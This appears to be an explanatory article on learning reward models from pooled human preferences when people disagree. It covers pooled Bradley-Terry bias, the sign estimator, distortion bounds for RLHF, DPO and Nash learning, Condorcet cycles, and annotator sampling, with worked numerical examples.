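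The dataset also uses deliberately varied candidate answers. Models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that this makes ordinary datasets inadequate for learning how people's values differ. If every candidate answer to a question about caring for elderly parents puts personal freedom first, people's choices between those answers can't show who would put family duty first.

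### Why a pooled fit can miss the average

A developer might settle for estimating each answer's average utility across people, where utility means one person's own reward for that answer. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices can get even this average wrong, however much data she has.

In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people have a utility of 1 for an answer, 30% have a utility of −10, and everyone has a utility of 0 for the alternative. The answer's average utility is −2.3. But the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so it wins 51% of comparisons. The pooled model therefore gives it a slightly positive reward and ranks it above the alternative. If the second group's utility were −1,000, the average would fall to −299.3, but the choices would hardly change.

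For linear utilities, let $\theta$ be a person's vector of weights. Aouad and colleagues show that if the differences in features between answers have a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the direction of

$$\mathbb{E}[w(\theta)\,\theta],$$

where $w(\theta)$ is the average variance of that person's choices. Someone who chooses one answer 50% of the time has a variance of 0.25 on that pair, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475. The fit therefore gives less weight to people with firm preferences.

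People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, contrary to the conclusion that it ignores them. As preferences get stronger, $w(\theta)$ falls only in inverse proportion to their strength, so a person's influence $w(\theta)\,\theta$ levels off instead of vanishing. Compared with a person whose utility differences have a standard deviation of 1, someone with the same tastes but ten times the intensity has about 1.9 times as much influence, and someone with 100 times the intensity has hardly any more than that.

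### The sign estimator

The sign estimator uses only the order of the rewards. It picks the reward function $u$ whose higher-scoring answer most often matches the person's choice, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2Y - 1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(u(x_1) - u(x_2)\big)\right],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person chose $x_1$ and 0 if they chose $x_2$.

The method assumes that people's deviations from the average are symmetric: for any pair of answers, a deviation in favour of one is as common as an equal deviation in favour of the other. Two answers with the same average utility therefore each win half the time, and raising the average utility of one makes it win more than half. This means the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so a reward function that matches the majority on every pair ranks the answers correctly. Normally distributed weights, a standard assumption in economics,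 meet this condition, but the pooled Bradley-Terry fit can still be biased under them.

The two-type population is not symmetric, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake there, because the worse answer still wins 51% of comparisons.

With linear utilities, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their size. Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof also requires that feature differences vary continuously and include small ones, and that enough people have weights close to the average. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data, regardless of the number of features $d$. For methods that estimate the whole distribution of weights, the error typically shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. However, the constant in the sign estimator's bound can grow exponentially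 with $d$.

They tested the method on 200 simulated people. For each one, GPT-4o-mini received a summary of a real American's survey answers and, for each of 43,834 pairs of answers, gave the probability that this person would prefer one to the other. They fitted a linear utility function to each simulated person and treated these functions as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs that the estimate ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%, even though the population did not meet the theory's assumptions.

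An alternative method used people's identities to sort them into groups and fitted a separate reward function to each group. It worked best with two groups, but even then it did worse than the sign estimator. Each person had made only five comparisons, which is little evidence for assigning anyone to a group. Since a single small model simulated everyone, the results may not carry over to disagreements between real people.

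### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss of average utility can get. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

The larger $s$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. Distortion is calculated for the worst possible population, assuming unlimited comparisons.

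If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $s = 1$, 2.5 for $s = 5$ and 5.0 for $s = 10$. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. When $s$ is small, an answer's win rate rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so counting choices is nearly the same as adding up utilities.

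For $s = 5$, suppose there are 1,000 answers. One person in 100 has a utility of 1 for answer $a$ and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for $a$ and 0.004 for each of the others. The few strong preferences for $a$ balance the many weak ones against it, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The average utility of $a$ is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but the pooled data don't distinguish $a$ from the rest. Guessing from these data will almost always select one of the other 999.

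Common methods can do much worse than this limit. One fits a single reward model and then trains the language model on it. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues prove the same bounds for both. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mixture.

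| Method | Distortion with no limit on training | Distortion when the model must stay close to its original outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, or DPO | at least about $s$, at most of order $s^2$ | can grow exponentially with $s$, or without limit |
| Nash learning | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about $s/2$ | at least about $s/2$ |

The last column matters most in practice, because developers usually restrict how far training can move a model. Distortion in that column has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. These results are worst cases over all populations, and a real population may lose far less.

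Asking each person for more comparisons doesn't help a method that ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound of about $s/2$ still applies to both the single reward model and Nash learning. But in the example with 1,000 answers, a developer who recorded who made each comparison could notice that one person in 100 chooses $a$ over everything else 99% of the time.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) studies how much information about users helps methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. Even a little information improves the result, and full feedback from every type of user allows these methods to learn the best policy given enough data. But Shirali and colleagues prove that no training objective of this kind can both reach the best policy and use data efficiently.

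### The number of values

A population may also hold many distinct values. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, estimate how much data a model needs for each. They consider $K$ values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. For each value, the model sees $Q$ statements that fit it and $Q$ that go against it, and learns which response people want to each. The bound on the share of new statements that the model gets wrong is

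$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

To bring this below 5%, $Q$ must be about 880 for ten values and 1,110 for 1,000 values. The exponential shrinks so fast that $Q$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $K$. The total number of statements still grows slightly faster than the number of values, from about 18,000 to 2.2 million.

The result depends on strict assumptions. The statements for each value form two tight clusters in the embedding, on opposite sides of a common centre, and different values vary in perpendicular directions. The embedding has at most $5Q$ coordinates. Each response is a single token, training adjusts only the last layer and stops early, and new statements come from the same distribution as the training data.

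Im and Li say that the data per value must grow with $\log K$, but an upper bound on the error shows only how much data is enough. The theorem also holds only with a certain probability, and by the printed formula, making that probability high takes far more data. For ten values, the probability is above zero only when $Q$ exceeds roughly 160,000. As $K$ grows, $Q$ must grow like $(\log K)^2$ to keep the probability high.

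The values in this model never conflict, since every statement has one correct response for everyone. The theorem therefore covers learning many things at once but doesn't cover disagreement between people. In experiments with up to 16 personality traits, the test errors of three language models rose roughly in proportion to the number of traits. This supports the prediction that learning slows as values are added, but doesn't test the logarithm.

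### Preference cycles

Disagreement can also produce pooled preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first group's order is $a, b, c$, the second's is $b, c, a$ and the third's is $c, a, b$. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each two thirds of the time. The pooled preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s.

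A Bradley-Terry model needs a reward difference of $\log 2$ to predict a win rate of two thirds. The three differences $r(a)-r(b)$, $r(b)-r(c)$ and $r(c)-r(a)$ always add up to zero, but here they would have to add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart use these win rates to study how the choice of embedding affects a reward model. Let $\bar p$ be the true pooled win rate for a pair and $\hat p$ the reward model's prediction. Let $\tilde p$ be the average win rate over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one. The excess loss, meaning the model's average log loss minus the lowest possible, splits exactly into two parts:

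$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the extra log loss from predicting $q$ when the true rate is $p$. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from win rates that the embedding can represent but the reward cannot fit.

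Suppose the answers have coordinates $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$ and $c = (1,1)$. An embedding that keeps only the first coordinate merges $a$ and $c$. Since $a$ beats $b$ two thirds of the time and $c$ beats $b$ one third of the time, the merged answer beats $b$ half the time, and the cycle disappears. An embedding that keeps both coordinates separates all three answers, and the cycle reappears. The losses per comparison between two different answers are as follows.

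| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both coordinates | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The finer embedding moves loss from one column to the other without changing the total. More generally, adding coordinates can't increase the total loss of the best reward function, because a reward function need not depend on them. Dong and colleagues prove that as the embedding gets finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. These bounds don't imply that the total loss is lowest at some intermediate level of fineness.

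In their experiments, the total was nevertheless often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They used joke ratings from the Jester dataset, rankings of sushi types, and human choices between chatbot answers from MT-Bench. In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased.

If each finer embedding preserves all the distinctions of the coarser one, a rising total means the reward function was not the best available. For the reward models, fitting may have stopped too early. The DPO rewards came from averaging the rewards implied by a fixed model over the answers that the embedding merged, rather than from fitting a new model at each dimension.

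### Which errors more data removes

Limited data is a better reason to choose an intermediate dimension. If a reward model has $d$ weights and fits the win rates well, estimating the weights from $n$ comparisons adds about $d/(2n)$ to the log loss. With 2,048 weights, the increase is about 0.010 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.001 for a million.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove the loss of 0.057 from the cycle. Removing it requires a different kind of model, such as a separate reward function for each of the three groups. If the developer needs one policy for everyone, Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time, and no other mixture of answers would be preferred to this one more than half the time. Even unlimited data would not remove the bias of the pooled Bradley-Terry fit or resolve the ambiguity of a 50% split when each person answers once.

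When people's preferences differ, the precision of an estimate can depend more on the number of people than on the number of comparisons. Suppose 3,000 people each make 70 choices between short and long answers, and half of them always prefer the short one. The standard error of the estimated share who prefer short answers is 0.9 percentage points. It would be 0.1 points if all 210,000 choices came from different people.

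Recruiting more annotators doesn't help if they differ from the users. If 20% of users hold a view but only 5% of the people who sign up as annotators do, the estimate will approach 5% as more annotators join. The developer could reweight the annotators, as an evaluator reweights test prompts, but only by characteristics she has recorded for both groups.
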